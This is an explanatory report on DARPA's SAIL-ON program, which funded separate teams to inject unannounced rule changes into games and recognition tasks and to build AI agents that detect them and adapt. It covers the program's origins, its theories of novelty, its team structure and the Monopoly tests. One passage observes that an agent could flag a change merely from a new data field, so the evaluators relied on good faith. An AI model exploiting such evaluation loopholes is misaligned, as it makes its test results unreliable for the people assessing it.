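# DARPA's SAIL-ON program: origins, aims, structure and end

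## How the program came about

SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) was a basic research program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). From 2019 to 2023, DARPA paid some teams to change the rules of games, simulations and recognition tasks without warning, and others to build AI systems that would detect the changes and recover. In the program, an "open world" was a setting that could change in ways neither an AI system nor its designers had allowed for.

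### DARPA and its program managers

The Department of Defense created DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), the agency has a little over 200 government employees, including about 100 program managers who oversee roughly $3 billion a year. It has no laboratories of its own and spends most of this money on contracts with companies, universities, nonprofits and federal laboratories. SAIL-ON belonged to one of DARPA's six technical offices, the Defense Sciences Office, which covers mathematics and modeling, the physical sciences, human-machine systems and social systems.

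Program managers at DARPA have more control over their programs than those at the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that funds research. Program managers there generally inherit a program and pick projects by a review panel's rankings. DARPA expects its managers to think up their own programs. They may ask for peer review but need not, and they can end a project that isn't working if the office director and the agency's director agree. Their terms generally run three to five years, and DARPA estimates that a quarter of its program managers turn over annually. Critics told Congress's researchers that this turnover makes the agency lose its institutional memory. It also means that a DARPA program tends to reflect one person's interests.

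To find researchers, the program manager issues a broad agency announcement (BAA), a public notice that describes a problem, states what the agency wants and invites anyone eligible to propose a way to achieve it. In its BAA for SAIL-ON, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), DARPA asked for "revolutionary advances" and ruled out research that would mainly make incremental improvements to existing practice.

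The Department of Defense numbers its categories of science spending, with 6.1 for basic research, 6.2 for applied research and 6.3 for advanced technology development. Basic research aims at knowledge, with no particular product in view, so a 6.1 program can succeed without producing anything that a military service could put into use. According to the Congressional Research Service, basic research made up 15 percent of DARPA's funding in fiscal 2021, compared with 39 percent for 6.2 and 44 percent for 6.3.

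### Ted Senator

Ted Senator joined DARPA's Defense Sciences Office in August 2018, six months before the agency announced SAIL-ON with him as its program manager. *Mr. Ted Senator*, DARPA's biography of him, credits him with more than 25 years of work on AI systems, including leading teams that built and deployed applications against terrorism, money laundering and stock market fraud. In government, he had founded and led the artificial intelligence division of the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, worked as an engineer for the Navy, and served as a senior science advisor at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. He had also previously managed programs at DARPA and at IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies. Between government jobs, he was a technical fellow and vice president at the contractor SAIC (now Leidos), founded the data science group at NASD Regulation,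 a forerunner of the brokerage regulator FINRA, and consulted for Booz Allen Hamilton. He holds degrees in physics and electrical engineering from MIT and was secretary-treasurer of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence for 15 years.

During his earlier period at DARPA, in the early 2000s, Senator ran the Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery program in the Information Awareness Office. He presented it at the agency's DARPATech conference in 2002, in a talk titled *Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery Program*. Its software was meant to extract relationships from text and find suspicious patterns in them. According to material posted by the digital-rights group EFF, the plan for fiscal 2003 was to detect patterns across several kinds of link, such as financial transactions, communications and travel, and to "adapt rapidly to new threat domains". Senator also managed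 Bio-Surveillance, which a DARPA speech from the period describes as a search for early warning of the release of biological agents.

Senator had formulated and led research in transfer learning, the reuse of what a system has learned on one task to help it with another. This is a better clue to SAIL-ON's origins than his work on fraud and terrorism, even though fraudsters and terrorists change their methods. In the SAIL-ON announcement, which gives him as technical contact, DARPA listed transfer learning among the approaches that had not succeeded with novelty. Its objection was that engineers carefully carry out the transfer before they deploy a system, not while it is in use. SAIL-ON can therefore be read as partly a second attempt at a problem Senator already knew well.

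Senator publicly argued that the program was needed because AI systems must cope with situations for which data can't be collected in advance. In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), the news release that introduced the program, he used self-driving cars as his example. Developers had made them work by collecting data from tens of millions of miles of driving, including rare events, on roads with known rules. Collecting similar data was impractical for military vehicles that travel off-road in hostile country and "constantly face novel conditions with high stakes", and Senator thought the problem was even harder for autonomous systems in the air and at sea.

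### AI Next and the "third wave"

A month after Senator arrived, DARPA's director, Steven Walker, announced a campaign called AI Next. He did so on 7 September 2018, at the close of a symposium for the agency's sixtieth anniversary. DARPA (2018) put the campaign's size at more than $2 billion over several years, across new and existing programs. Walker spoke of a five-year plan of "almost $2 billion", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*. According to DARPA's later summary, *AI Next*, the portfolio included about 50 programs.

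As part of the campaign, DARPA divided AI into three waves. In the first, from the 1960s, programmers wrote down expert knowledge as rules. DARPA's usual example of a success is tax preparation software. These systems did narrow tasks well but broke easily, and writing the rules was slow and expensive. The second wave, from the 1990s, was machine learning, in which programs find statistical patterns in large amounts of data. DARPA objected that machine learning needs a great deal of high-quality data, offers limited guarantees of performance, cannot explain its results and does not adapt when conditions change. The third wave, which did not yet exist, would consist of systems capable of "contextual adaptation", meaning that they would understand their situation and adjust to it. Walker complained that the training of existing machines "must cover every eventuality, which is not only costly,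 but ultimately impossible". He wanted machines that could recognize new situations and environments and adapt to them.

That is very nearly a description of SAIL-ON, but it is unclear whether the program formally belonged to AI Next. DARPA did not mention the campaign when it announced SAIL-ON, nor does it do so on the program's web page, *SAIL-ON*. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* does not name SAIL-ON either. It sorts the work into five areas: new capabilities, robust AI, adversarial AI, high-performance AI and next-generation AI. Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, described AI Next at length in a statement to a Senate subcommittee on 12 March 2019, a month after SAIL-ON was announced. The statement, *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Highnam, 2019), discusses three AI programs by name, none of them SAIL-ON. The omission is weak evidence, since by his own count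 DARPA was then funding more than 24 programs to advance the state of the art in AI.

GovCIO Media's *DOD Wants Third-Wave AI Tech*, a trade press article, counts SAIL-ON among the projects in AI Next but doesn't cite a DARPA list. Walker had said that AI Next would include all of the agency's AI investments, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. DARPA had also promised several new BAAs on AI within 12 months, and it issued the one for SAIL-ON after six. SAIL-ON's place in AI Next is therefore a safe inference from scope, date and theme.

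### A line in the budget

A second inference is that DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) may contain the program's earliest budget trace. The agency prepared the document in March 2019 for its fiscal 2020 request, but it also gives plans for fiscal 2019, which ended that September. In the basic research account, under the heading "Complex Hybrid Systems", DARPA planned to begin work in fiscal 2019 on AI that could "handle unknown unknowns gracefully" even while what the agency called "the AI Complete problem" remained unsolved.

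Unknown unknowns are things nobody realized they should prepare for. Researchers call a problem AI-complete when solving it would take a machine with the general intelligence of a person. DARPA had a more modest aim. It wanted a system that could cope with surprises, without waiting for someone to work out how to build a machine as versatile as a person.

The entry does not name SAIL-ON. The sentence probably refers to the program in its preparatory stage, but it is not conclusive on its own. The subject and year fit, and the heading "Complex Hybrid Systems" covers work on human-machine systems, which is part of the Defense Sciences Office's field. Other programs that the sentence might have described have their own entries a few pages on. These include Machine Common Sense, which aimed at everyday reasoning, and Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, which dealt with inputs that an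 attacker has doctored. However, the fiscal 2020 plans under the same heading return to the design of human-machine teams and drop the unknown unknowns, although SAIL-ON did most of its first year's work in fiscal 2020. DARPA may have moved the program to another budget line.

### From announcement to start

DARPA announced the program on 14 February 2019. In the release, Senator asked readers to imagine that somebody changes the rules of chess in the middle of a game. The board might become larger, the object might become to capture all the opponent's pawns instead of checkmating the king, or rooks might start to move like bishops. He asked whether an AI system could work out what had changed and adapt.

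The three changes differ in how quickly they become apparent. A program built for 64 squares may be unable to represent a larger board at all, so it fails immediately and visibly. An opponent reveals the rook's new diagonal move the first time they play it. A new object of the game is harder to detect, because every move is still legal and the only clue is that the opponent tries unusually hard to capture pawns, so a chess engine could go on defending its king for a long time even though the king's safety no longer affects the result.

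Senator then listed what a system must do, in order. It has to recognize that the world has changed, characterize the change, adapt its response and, "once it learns to adapt", update its model of the world. Although an updated model would help a system plan its response, the system can often respond sensibly before it understands very much, for instance by playing cautiously, and revise its model when it has more evidence. DARPA tied the list to the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), the military's scheme for decisions under pressure, and wanted machines that could go through the loop themselves, without retraining on a large data set.

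On 5 March DARPA held a Proposers Day for SAIL-ON in Arlington, Virginia, where it briefed possible bidders on the planned program. Over the next two days it held a colloquium on AI in nearby Alexandria. DARPA (2018) had advertised the colloquium as a way to make the agency's AI research better known under the larger AI Next campaign. The agency issued the BAA, number HR001119S0038, on 15 March.

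In it, DARPA made a fuller case for the program, mostly by describing how earlier approaches had failed. Expert systems were brittle and cost too much to keep updating as the world changed. Case-based reasoning was supposed to adapt old solutions to new problems, but in practice it had turned into looking up similar old problems. The game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero (Go) and Libratus (poker) learned from huge numbers of examples in which the rules never changed. DARPA also criticized deep learning because imperceptible changes to an example can throw it off. That is a real weakness, but it is beside the point here because it can occur even when the world hasn't changed. The agency was fairer to open-set classification, a small line of research on systems that detect when an input fits none of their known categories. It credited that work with reasonable accuracy on well-defined tasks, such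 as spotting letters mixed into a set of handwritten digits, but noted that it did not extend to changes of environment, task, context or goal.

DARPA already had Lifelong Learning Machines, a program it had announced in 2017 on AI that could "recover from surprises", as Highnam put it to the senators. The most distinctive complaint in the SAIL-ON announcement was about testing. DARPA wrote that when researchers had tested AI on novelty, the people who built the solution had also created the novelty. A team that creates its own surprises knows what is coming and will find it hard not to build for it. The field also had no systematic measure of novelty, so researchers had no good way to tell whether one surprise was harder than another. SAIL-ON would have separate teams create the novelty, here meaning any situation that violates an assumption about agents, their environment or how they interact.

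Bidders had only 18 days after the BAA came out to submit abstracts, which were due on 2 April. Full proposals were due on 10 May, and the program was planned to start on 1 October 2019. Work seems to have begun slightly later, in November 2019, according to Baker (2020) in *Want to Teach An AI Novelty?*, an article for the University of Southern California's engineering school. Baker gives that date for the whole program, but it may be when the team at the university's Information Sciences Institute, one of the organizations DARPA funded, started its own work.

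## What the program meant by novelty, and what it set out to do

In the BAA for SAIL-ON, DARPA defined novelty as "situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". Elsewhere it placed these assumptions in the world model of an agent, meaning the AI system under test. By this definition, a situation is novel only relative to a particular agent, because it violates something the agent or its designers assumed.

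Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a missile in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*. If an agent's model gives enemy missiles a maximum range of 50 km, a missile that flies 51 km is, strictly speaking, novel to that agent, although such small variations are normal in the real world. It would not be novel to an agent whose model allowed for some variation.

By this test, a letter is novel to an image classifier trained only on digits, and extra columns are novel to a chess program built for 64 squares. An opponent's unfamiliar opening is harder to classify because the answer depends on how the program works. It defeats a program that relies on a stored book of openings, but a program that searches all the legal moves doesn't rely on its opponent choosing a familiar opening, so under a strict reading of the definition the opening isn't novel to it.

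When an imperceptible change to a picture changes a classifier's answer, it violates the implicit assumption that pictures that look alike will get the same label. Because that assumption is about how the classifier itself works, the term "novelty" better describes a case where an adversary unexpectedly starts altering pictures.

The word "implicit" matters a great deal here, because nobody can list all the implicit assumptions in a complicated system. After almost any failure, somebody can find one that the situation violated, so the definition is better at explaining failures than at predicting them. Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, one of the teams that built agents, took a relaxed view of the definition. In a set of slides called *OpenMIND*, under the heading "Formal Definition of Novelty", they wrote: "I know it when I see it, because I haven't seen it before." They added that some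 novelties are opportunities, some are impediments and some are irrelevant. In Polycraft, a game like Minecraft, an axe reduces the effort of breaking trees into logs, so an agent that finds one should use it. If the agent finds only the recipe for an axe, it should ignore it, because making the axe takes more effort than it can save in a game.

### Neighboring problems

In *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, Langley (2022) stated the idea as a problem. An agent has enough expertise to do its tasks acceptably until a sudden, unannounced change to the environment degrades its performance. From limited experience, the agent must determine when the change occurred and what revised expertise would restore acceptable performance. His example is a drone exploring the Amazon rainforest, where a spider's web might tangle a rotor, a large bird might attack from above, or humidity might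 cause intermittent shorts in the camera controller.

Open-set classification covers only new classes of input. In transfer learning, engineers know in advance that the task will change, but the drone gets no such warning. Lifelong learning, in which a system keeps learning new tasks during use, is the closest related field, and the difference is one of degree. According to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective that Senator co-wrote, change in lifelong learning is typically more gradual and stays within the agent's abilities, whereas many open-world problems require immediate adaptation.

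Langley, like Holder and colleagues, describes changes that make an agent perform worse. The definition in the BAA does not require a drop in performance, and the useful axe would not cause one. In practice, though, a program about recovering from surprises was bound to focus mostly on harmful ones.

### DARPA's case, premise by premise

The argument for the program began with war, because DARPA expected the armed forces to use AI widely and military operations typically involve novel situations. Chadwick and colleagues cite NATO's 1999 bombing campaign against Serbia as an example of such novelty. Serbian troops were more steadfast and better equipped than expected, and they unexpectedly used missiles with radar emission control. Their air defenses also forced allied aircraft to fly higher than planned, which made targets harder to locate.

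War is full of surprises, but a machine doesn't necessarily have to deal with them alone. Where there is time, a system that notices something odd and hands the decision to a person may be good enough. Chadwick and colleagues also point out that soldiers train on a vast array of "what if" scenarios, so that ideally they are ready for nearly every reasonable novelty. Such preparation evidently helps people a lot, though DARPA thought it inadequate for machines.

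The second premise was that existing methods assume a fixed world. This was a strong criticism of the learning systems of 2019, and Langley explains why their methods would not help much after a surprise. The usual classifiers learn in batches from many labeled examples. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, typically needs many runs on a simulator, and there would be no simulator for an unforeseen environment.

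Self-driving cars fit the argument less well because, as DARPA acknowledged, they do handle novel situations, by retraining. The objection is therefore that retraining is slow and that developers have to do it.

DARPA overstated its case when it wrote that past approaches "have not succeeded at handling novelty". In the same document, it suggested that bidders might use anomaly detection, fault diagnosis and recovery, plan recognition or belief revision. These were established lines of research, and each deals with some way the world can depart from expectations. Holder and colleagues were fairer in 2025, when they listed many of the same methods and concluded that none was sufficient alone.

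The best parts of DARPA's case were its two complaints about research practice, that researchers invented the novelty they tested on and that they had no measure of it. Holder and colleagues repeat the complaint about testing and blame the practice for over-engineered systems that fail in real use. Researchers did lack a measure, but DARPA also assumed, though nobody had shown it in 2019, that research could produce one that worked for both chess and image recognition.

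### Three goals and a theory

DARPA set the program three goals. The first was to develop scientific principles for quantifying and characterizing novelty in open worlds. The second was to create AI systems that act "appropriately and effectively" in such worlds. The third was to demonstrate and evaluate these systems in multiple domains, one of them from the Department of Defense's work. The program used "domain" to mean a task setting, such as chess or recognizing cars in pictures.

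The agency also named a more ambitious aim, "an accurate and accepted theory of novelty". The theory was to include qualitative descriptions as well as quantitative measures that corresponded to how difficult a novelty is for AI systems. DARPA wanted the department to be able to use the results to design and evaluate AI for open worlds. Such a theory would let an engineer estimate in advance how badly a given kind of surprise would hurt a system. The program could still show that certain agents had coped with certain surprises if it produced no theory, but those results would be hard to extend to other surprises.

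### The novelty hierarchy

DARPA intended the theory to develop from the novelty hierarchy, a list of kinds of novelty meant to apply in any domain. It included a numbered prototype in the BAA and acknowledged that the levels might be in the wrong order and that some might be missing or redundant. It also acknowledged that the list left out other dimensions, such as whether a novelty is local or global and how often it occurs. Bidders could propose their own versions if they gave examples for every level in at least two domains.

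A Novelty Working Group drawn from the program's teams then revised the list. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2022) credits 16 teams and three individual researchers with contributing to it. The final version has eight types in three groups, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with examples from chess.

| Group | Type | What is new | Chess example |
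|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | Things that do not act by choice | The board has more columns |
| | Agents | Things that act by choice | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| | Actions | The behavior of outside agents | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Static relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
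| | Interactions | Behavior that affects several entities | A piece that captures another is also removed |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | Elements independent of any specific entity | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| | Goals | The objectives of outside agents | A player must capture one of each type of piece to win |
| | Events | Series of changes that no agent directly wills | Captured pieces return after a delay |

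Some published versions have "rules" in sixth place instead of "environment". Doctor and colleagues defined rules as global constraints that affect all entities, like the rule in Monopoly that a player with no money cannot spend any. Chadwick and colleagues still listed rules in February 2023, as did *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* that December. But *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) reproduces a version from about January 2022 that already has "environments", and *NovPhy* (2023), which describes a testbed for physical reasoning, also uses that term. Some researchers probably kept copying an older table. The newer label suits physical settings better, because wind, darkness and temperature changes are not rules in any ordinary sense.

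There was also confusion about whether a change of goal counted as a novelty. When DARPA announced the program, Senator's chess example included a change in the object of the game, which changes what the agent must do to win. But Chadwick and colleagues thought that changing the agent's own goal would defeat the purpose of the experiment, and Musliner and colleagues wrote that "new goals are not the novelties". The final list limits goal novelties to the objectives of outside agents, yet its chess example seems to change the game for both players.

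The other boundaries are also unclear. In the test scenario that Chadwick and colleagues describe, a fighter jet must destroy an ammunition store guarded by missile launchers. They class a launcher that becomes mobile as an action novelty, but as an interaction novelty if it also moves toward the jet. An additional launcher is an agent novelty, and an enemy jet that arrives halfway through is an event novelty. They acknowledge that some novelties fit several levels and say they chose the best fit for each. Molineaux and colleagues report that the groups generating novelty for the program applied different standards because the definitions were ambiguous.

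By then, Molineaux and colleagues were keeping the word "hierarchy" "for historical reasons" and required no ranking among the types. Chadwick and colleagues say that higher levels aren't necessarily harder to detect or adapt to. DARPA had wanted to characterize both types and degrees of novelty. The working group produced a usable list of types, but the order of the list did not indicate the degree of novelty.

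### Two formal theories

The first attempt at a rigorous theory came early. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, started from the fact that an agent never has direct access to the world, only to observations of it. They therefore distinguished between the state of the world, what the agent observes and the agent's internal state. For a given task, a researcher chooses a function *D* that measures how dissimilar two states of the world are, and a threshold *δ* below which differences don't matter. If *E* is the set of all world states the agent has experienced, whether or not it remembers them, then a new state *w′* is a world novelty when

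$$\min_{w \in E} D(w, w') > \delta$$

A state is novel if it differs from even the most similar state in the agent's past by more than a set threshold. Observation novelty applies the same test to what the agent can observe. Agent novelty occurs when the agent fails to match an observation to anything it knows. The framework also includes regret, or how much worse the agent's action turned out than the best available action would have.

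These do not always occur together, and Boult and colleagues named the combinations. A novelty is imperceptible if the world has changed but the observations have not. It is ignored if the agent does not register it, and managed if it has almost no effect on the agent's performance. A faux novelty is a false alarm, such as a transmission glitch that makes a familiar scene look new.

The researchers tested the framework on CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, but not the strength of gravity. To the researchers' surprise, an agent that kept using the old, now incorrect, value for gravity did just as well under reasonable changes in gravity. A steady sideways force on the cart did worsen its performance, because the force changed which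 way the agent needed to push.

Boult and colleagues also argued that no theory that generates novelties can be complete, because a fixed set of worlds and transformations is itself a closed world. If so, the same limit applies to SAIL-ON's novelty generators, the software that introduced novel situations into a domain. The generators can still test an agent, because a novelty need only lie outside what the agent and its designers assumed, even if it is familiar to whoever wrote the generator. Langley also argued that open-world learning can be constrained. An agent with little experience of a change can learn from it only if most of what it already knows still holds.

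A more serious limitation is that the framework leaves the choice of *D*, *δ* and regret to the researcher, so it gave the program a vocabulary but no common scale. Each set of choices yields a different theory, and the framework's developers say there are infinitely many for any task.

Molineaux and colleagues also objected that if novelty depends on experience, two agents can't face the same novelty unless their pasts are identical, which makes it hard to compare agents fairly. They instead defined novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has seen. They based their formal language on PDDL, which planning researchers use to describe actions and their effects. An R-transformation changes how the world works, for example by adding an action, while a T-transformation changes the scenarios an agent faces, including the starting conditions and the scoring.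 They used these transformations to write a formal test for each of the eight types of novelty. For instance, a change has goal novelty if it replaces the way performance is calculated.

This suits a test program better, since every agent has to face the same change. It also allows novelties to be generated at random, without an expert inventing each one. But it departs from the idea in the BAA, because a change can now count as novel even if it violates none of the agent's assumptions. Molineaux and colleagues admit that the language cannot describe changes in what an agent can observe, such as the loss of a GPS signal, and that the type of a novelty sometimes depends on how a person chose to describe the environment. The program ended with two formal theories that disagree about what novelty is relative to.

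### The missing measure of difficulty

Neither theory let researchers predict how hard a novelty would be. Doctor and colleagues approached the problem through the complexity of a domain, which concerns its whole space of possibilities. They distinguished this from difficulty, the challenge that a specific novelty poses within that space. Part of a domain's complexity is intrinsic and exists without any agent, while the rest is extrinsic and depends on the agent and its skills. They proposed estimating complexity from the number of possible states and actions, the rarity of successful paths and the diversity of the information an agent needs.

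Their examples show that counting a maze's paths or objects isn't enough to tell how hard it is. Adding paths makes a maze harder if only one leads out, but not if they all do. Adding a boulder can make it easier by blocking a wrong turn. Doctor and colleagues called their work an early attempt and left open whether tasks in a more complex domain are always harder.

They also used CartPole to study deep Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error with a neural network. They asked how many layers the network needed when gravity in the test differed from gravity in training. Good performance took more layers, especially when gravity increased. By contrast, the agent that Boult and colleagues tested, which simulated the result of each push before choosing, had no trouble with changes in gravity.

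In the meantime, the teams that generated novelty labeled it easy, medium or hard. Chadwick and colleagues proposed, for example, to draw the enemy's missile range from distributions centered on 50, 55 and 60 km. This assumes that the agent will find a bigger change harder, which is plausible for missiles but still a guess.

When Holder and colleagues listed the program's lessons in 2025, they wrote that there is "no clear way" to measure a task's difficulty in advance and no clear set of variables that determines it. They added that difficulty depends heavily on the agent's abilities.

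## How the work was divided, phased and paid for

DARPA divided SAIL-ON into three technical areas (TAs) that ran at the same time. TA1 teams created the novelty, and TA2 teams built the agents that had to cope with it. TA3, a government team, checked the agents' results and prepared a final test on a military task. In the BAA, DARPA invited bids for TA1 and TA2 only. It planned to staff TA3 from government laboratories and federally funded research centers.

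### The three technical areas

DARPA asked each TA1 team to choose one domain and write a novelty generator for it. The domain had to have an existing AI system that could do the task, such as a chess program or an object recognizer, so that researchers would know how well a machine performed without novelty. The generator had to cover every level of the novelty hierarchy, and the team had to be able to identify the level of any given novelty. The team also had to provide a programming interface for connecting other teams' agents. Above all, DARPA wanted novelties that neither the agents nor their developers could easily predict. It preferred generators that created situations unpredictably to ones that picked from a large prepared set.

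DARPA planned to test each TA2 agent in several domains, but not all, and to test agents from at least two teams in each domain. This made it harder to succeed with tricks that work only in Monopoly, because the same agent might also be tested on image recognition. Bidders could ask for hints from the generator, such as a notice that a change had occurred, but they had to explain how they would minimize this help.

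The main variable in the tests was to be how much experience the agent had of the change, for example the number of poker hands it had played since sevens became wild. An agent that recovered after ten hands would therefore look better than one that needed a thousand, even if both eventually played equally well.

TA3 had to verify the TA2 systems independently in every phase. It also had to prepare and run the military test, including making any changes the agents needed to take part.

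The rule of one domain per TA1 team did not hold in practice. Holder and colleagues count six evaluation teams but list generators for seven domains: Angry Birds, CartPole, Minecraft, Monopoly, the shooting game ViZDoom, image recognition and activity recognition. According to Baker, the team from the University of Southern California (USC) and Purdue University also started with two domains, Monopoly at USC and ride-sharing at Purdue. Ride-sharing does not appear in the 2025 list, so it may never have become one of the program's main test domains.

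### One novelty, from generator to agent

The Monopoly generator is called GNOME, for Generating Novelty in Open-world Multi-agent Environments. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes it as it stood soon after a public demonstration in late 2020. GNOME has a simulator that plays the standard US game and a separate generator that alters the game. It could produce hundreds of novelties, but for the program's tests the USC team used an unpublished library of about 45 to 50.

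For example, in one novelty from the public demonstration, the generator increases the number of dice to a random number from three to five at the start of each game. In the normal game, a player on Park Place has a 1/36 chance of reaching Boardwalk, two squares ahead, by rolling two ones. With three or more dice, the shortest possible move is three squares, so this becomes impossible. Owning neighboring properties of one color becomes less profitable because opponents are less likely to land on one after another. The four railroads are spread around the board and still bring in a lot of rent, so a good agent should try to buy them.

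Before the test, the TA2 team handed over its agent and the USC team connected it to the simulator. There was usually a trial period to make sure the agent didn't crash. The agent's three opponents were programs with fixed strategies.

The agent then played a series of games, called a tournament. In a tournament of 40 games, for instance, the first nine might be normal and the other 31 might use the extra dice. The agent's builders did not know when the change would come, and the starting point varied slightly between tournaments. The agent had to signal once it was confident that something had changed. Meanwhile it had to keep playing to win and could not go offline to retrain. Because Monopoly depends so much on luck, the USC team ran several tournaments for each novelty. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), which describes one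 of the Monopoly agents, reports trials of 100 games each.

A loaded die is much harder to notice than extra dice, because the only evidence is that some numbers come up too often. Small differences in a novelty can also determine whether it matters. If only Boardwalk turns lime green, its owner can build houses there immediately, because Monopoly requires a player to own every property of a color before building and Boardwalk is now the only one of its color. If Park Place turns lime green too, the two still form a pair and the strategy stays the same.

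Some novelties disrupted the game itself. In one from the demonstration, every property except Boardwalk and Park Place turns green. If different players own those two, the programmed agents usually refuse to sell to each other. Everyone keeps collecting $200 per lap, and the game can go on forever.

GNOME only partly matched what DARPA had asked for. Its library of 45 to 50 novelties was closer to a prepared set than to a generator that creates new ones, although drawing the number of dice at random added some unpredictability. The novelties were unpredictable mostly because the USC team didn't reveal them.

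### Keeping makers and solvers apart

DARPA separated the two groups because it objected to researchers testing their systems on surprises they had designed themselves. Holder and colleagues call the separation a "firewall". Musliner and colleagues call the tests "single-blind" and describe them as an innovation of the program. Kejriwal and Thomas call them "double-blind", meaning that independent teams build the agents and run the experiments. "Single-blind" is closer to standard usage, because the evaluators knew what they had changed and when.

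An organization could bid for both TA1 and TA2, but it had to submit separate proposals. In each, it had to explain how it would keep its agent from having an advantage over other teams' agents when tested on its own generator. DARPA suggested that the bidder could stop its two groups of researchers from sharing information or agree to have its agent tested only in other teams' domains. The rule was partly for fairness, but DARPA also worried that a generator might subtly and unintentionally favor a particular approach to building agents.

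The firewall had gaps, some of them deliberate. TA2 teams helped revise the novelty hierarchy, so they knew what kinds of change to expect. Every performer's contract required teams to share the information needed for joint work, and DARPA expected them to sign agreements on this within three months of the award. TA2 teams also gave TA1 teams feedback on their generators and received a few example novelties in advance. The USC team periodically released some of the novelties it had used in tests so that teams could improve before the next round. An agent that did well had therefore coped with a new example of a kind of change its builders knew to expect. That is harder than passing a test the builders wrote themselves, but easier than coping with something nobody on the program had thought of.

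An agent can also report a novelty without understanding anything about the game if the simulator starts sending it a new data field. Kejriwal and Thomas expected teams not to exploit such clues and acknowledged that the tests needed "an element of good faith".

Holder and colleagues, the program's organizers, conceded in 2025 that hiding the novelties and the methods for generating them makes it difficult for peer reviewers to verify the results. A reviewer who doesn't know what changed can't easily judge whether the change was hard, or whether an agent recovered by understanding it or by luck. They argue that the separation is nonetheless "essential to build open-world agents", since a team that knows the novelties can design for them.

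This reply is a reason to keep a novelty secret until the last test that uses it, but not afterwards, when publication would let outsiders repeat the test. DARPA didn't generally want secrecy. It expected to place no restrictions on publishing the research, anticipated no classified work in TA1 or TA2, and strongly encouraged teams to make their software available on open-source terms. Releasing used novelties, as the USC team did, partly solves the problem, but each release uses up part of a library that takes work to build.

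### Three phases

DARPA planned the program for 42 months, starting on 1 October 2019. The dates in the table follow from that assumed start.

| Phase | Planned dates | TA1 and TA2 | Military test (TA3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (18 months) | October 2019 to March 2021 | Set up the infrastructure and develop first capabilities | Set criteria and compare possible applications, from which DARPA chooses one |
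| 2 (12 months) | April 2021 to March 2022 | Improve the agents and face harder challenges | Build a novelty generator for the chosen application |
| 3 (12 months) | April 2022 to March 2023 | Improve the agents further and face still harder challenges | Improve the generator and run the test |

DARPA committed only to the first phase. Bidders had to give full prices for all three phases, but the second and third were options that DARPA could take up or decline for each team, depending on its budget and the team's progress. The agency could therefore drop a weak team without canceling a contract, and it knew in advance what continuing with a good one would cost. Each phase was to have a midterm and a final evaluation. DARPA planned to use the midterm results partly to check its own targets and lower any that were too ambitious.

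The work started almost two months late but otherwise seems to have kept to the plan. Kitware, a computer vision company, led one of the agent teams. According to Federal Compass' *Defense Award*, a commercial summary of federal contract data, DARPA awarded Kitware's contract on 27 November 2019, with an expected completion date of 20 May 2023. That is about a week short of the three and a half years that Kitware (2020) announced for the program, which included an initial phase of 18 months. Musliner and colleagues present results from months 12 and 18, and the second set fits the end of the first phase. Holder and colleagues report three major evaluations, each with more types of novelty and more domains than the last, and say that the program finished in 2023. None of these sources indicates that DARPA extended the program as a whole.

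The military test probably came late in the third phase, because in a February 2023 paper Chadwick and colleagues still describe experiments with the program's agents in military environments as future work.

It is less clear whether every team stayed to the end. Holder and colleagues give the number of teams that DARPA selected but not the number that reached the third phase. They say that by the end each agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three domains, as well as in the military one. This would have been hard for a team that had worked mainly on images, but that doesn't show that any team left. Kitware's expected completion date doesn't show that Kitware stayed to the end either, because a contract's final date can include options that the agency has yet to take up.

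### Who took part

DARPA selected ten agent teams and six evaluation teams. USC's Information Sciences Institute and Purdue formed one of the evaluation teams. Musliner and colleagues thank three others, at the University of Texas at Dallas, the Australian National University and Washington State University, for making the tests of their agent possible. They also thank the Naval Research Laboratory, which was probably part of the government's TA3 team. Its researchers worked on the military domain with researchers from the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific and CUBRC, a research organization in Buffalo, New York.

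The agent teams had different backgrounds. Kitware worked with Terrance Boult of the University of Colorado Colorado Springs and Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame, both known for research on recognition in open worlds. Another team with expertise in computer vision came from the University of Maryland, with partners at Columbia and Carnegie Mellon, according to *Shrivastava Receives $2.5M from DARPA to Teach AI Systems Adaption* (2020), an announcement by the university's institute for advanced computer studies (UMIACS). Murray's *ICS Researchers Receive $1.6M DARPA Grant to Advance Machine Learning* reports that the research institute SRI International led a team that included the University of Washington and the University of California, Irvine. The Irvine group concentrated on detecting novelty from subtle changes in streams of data.

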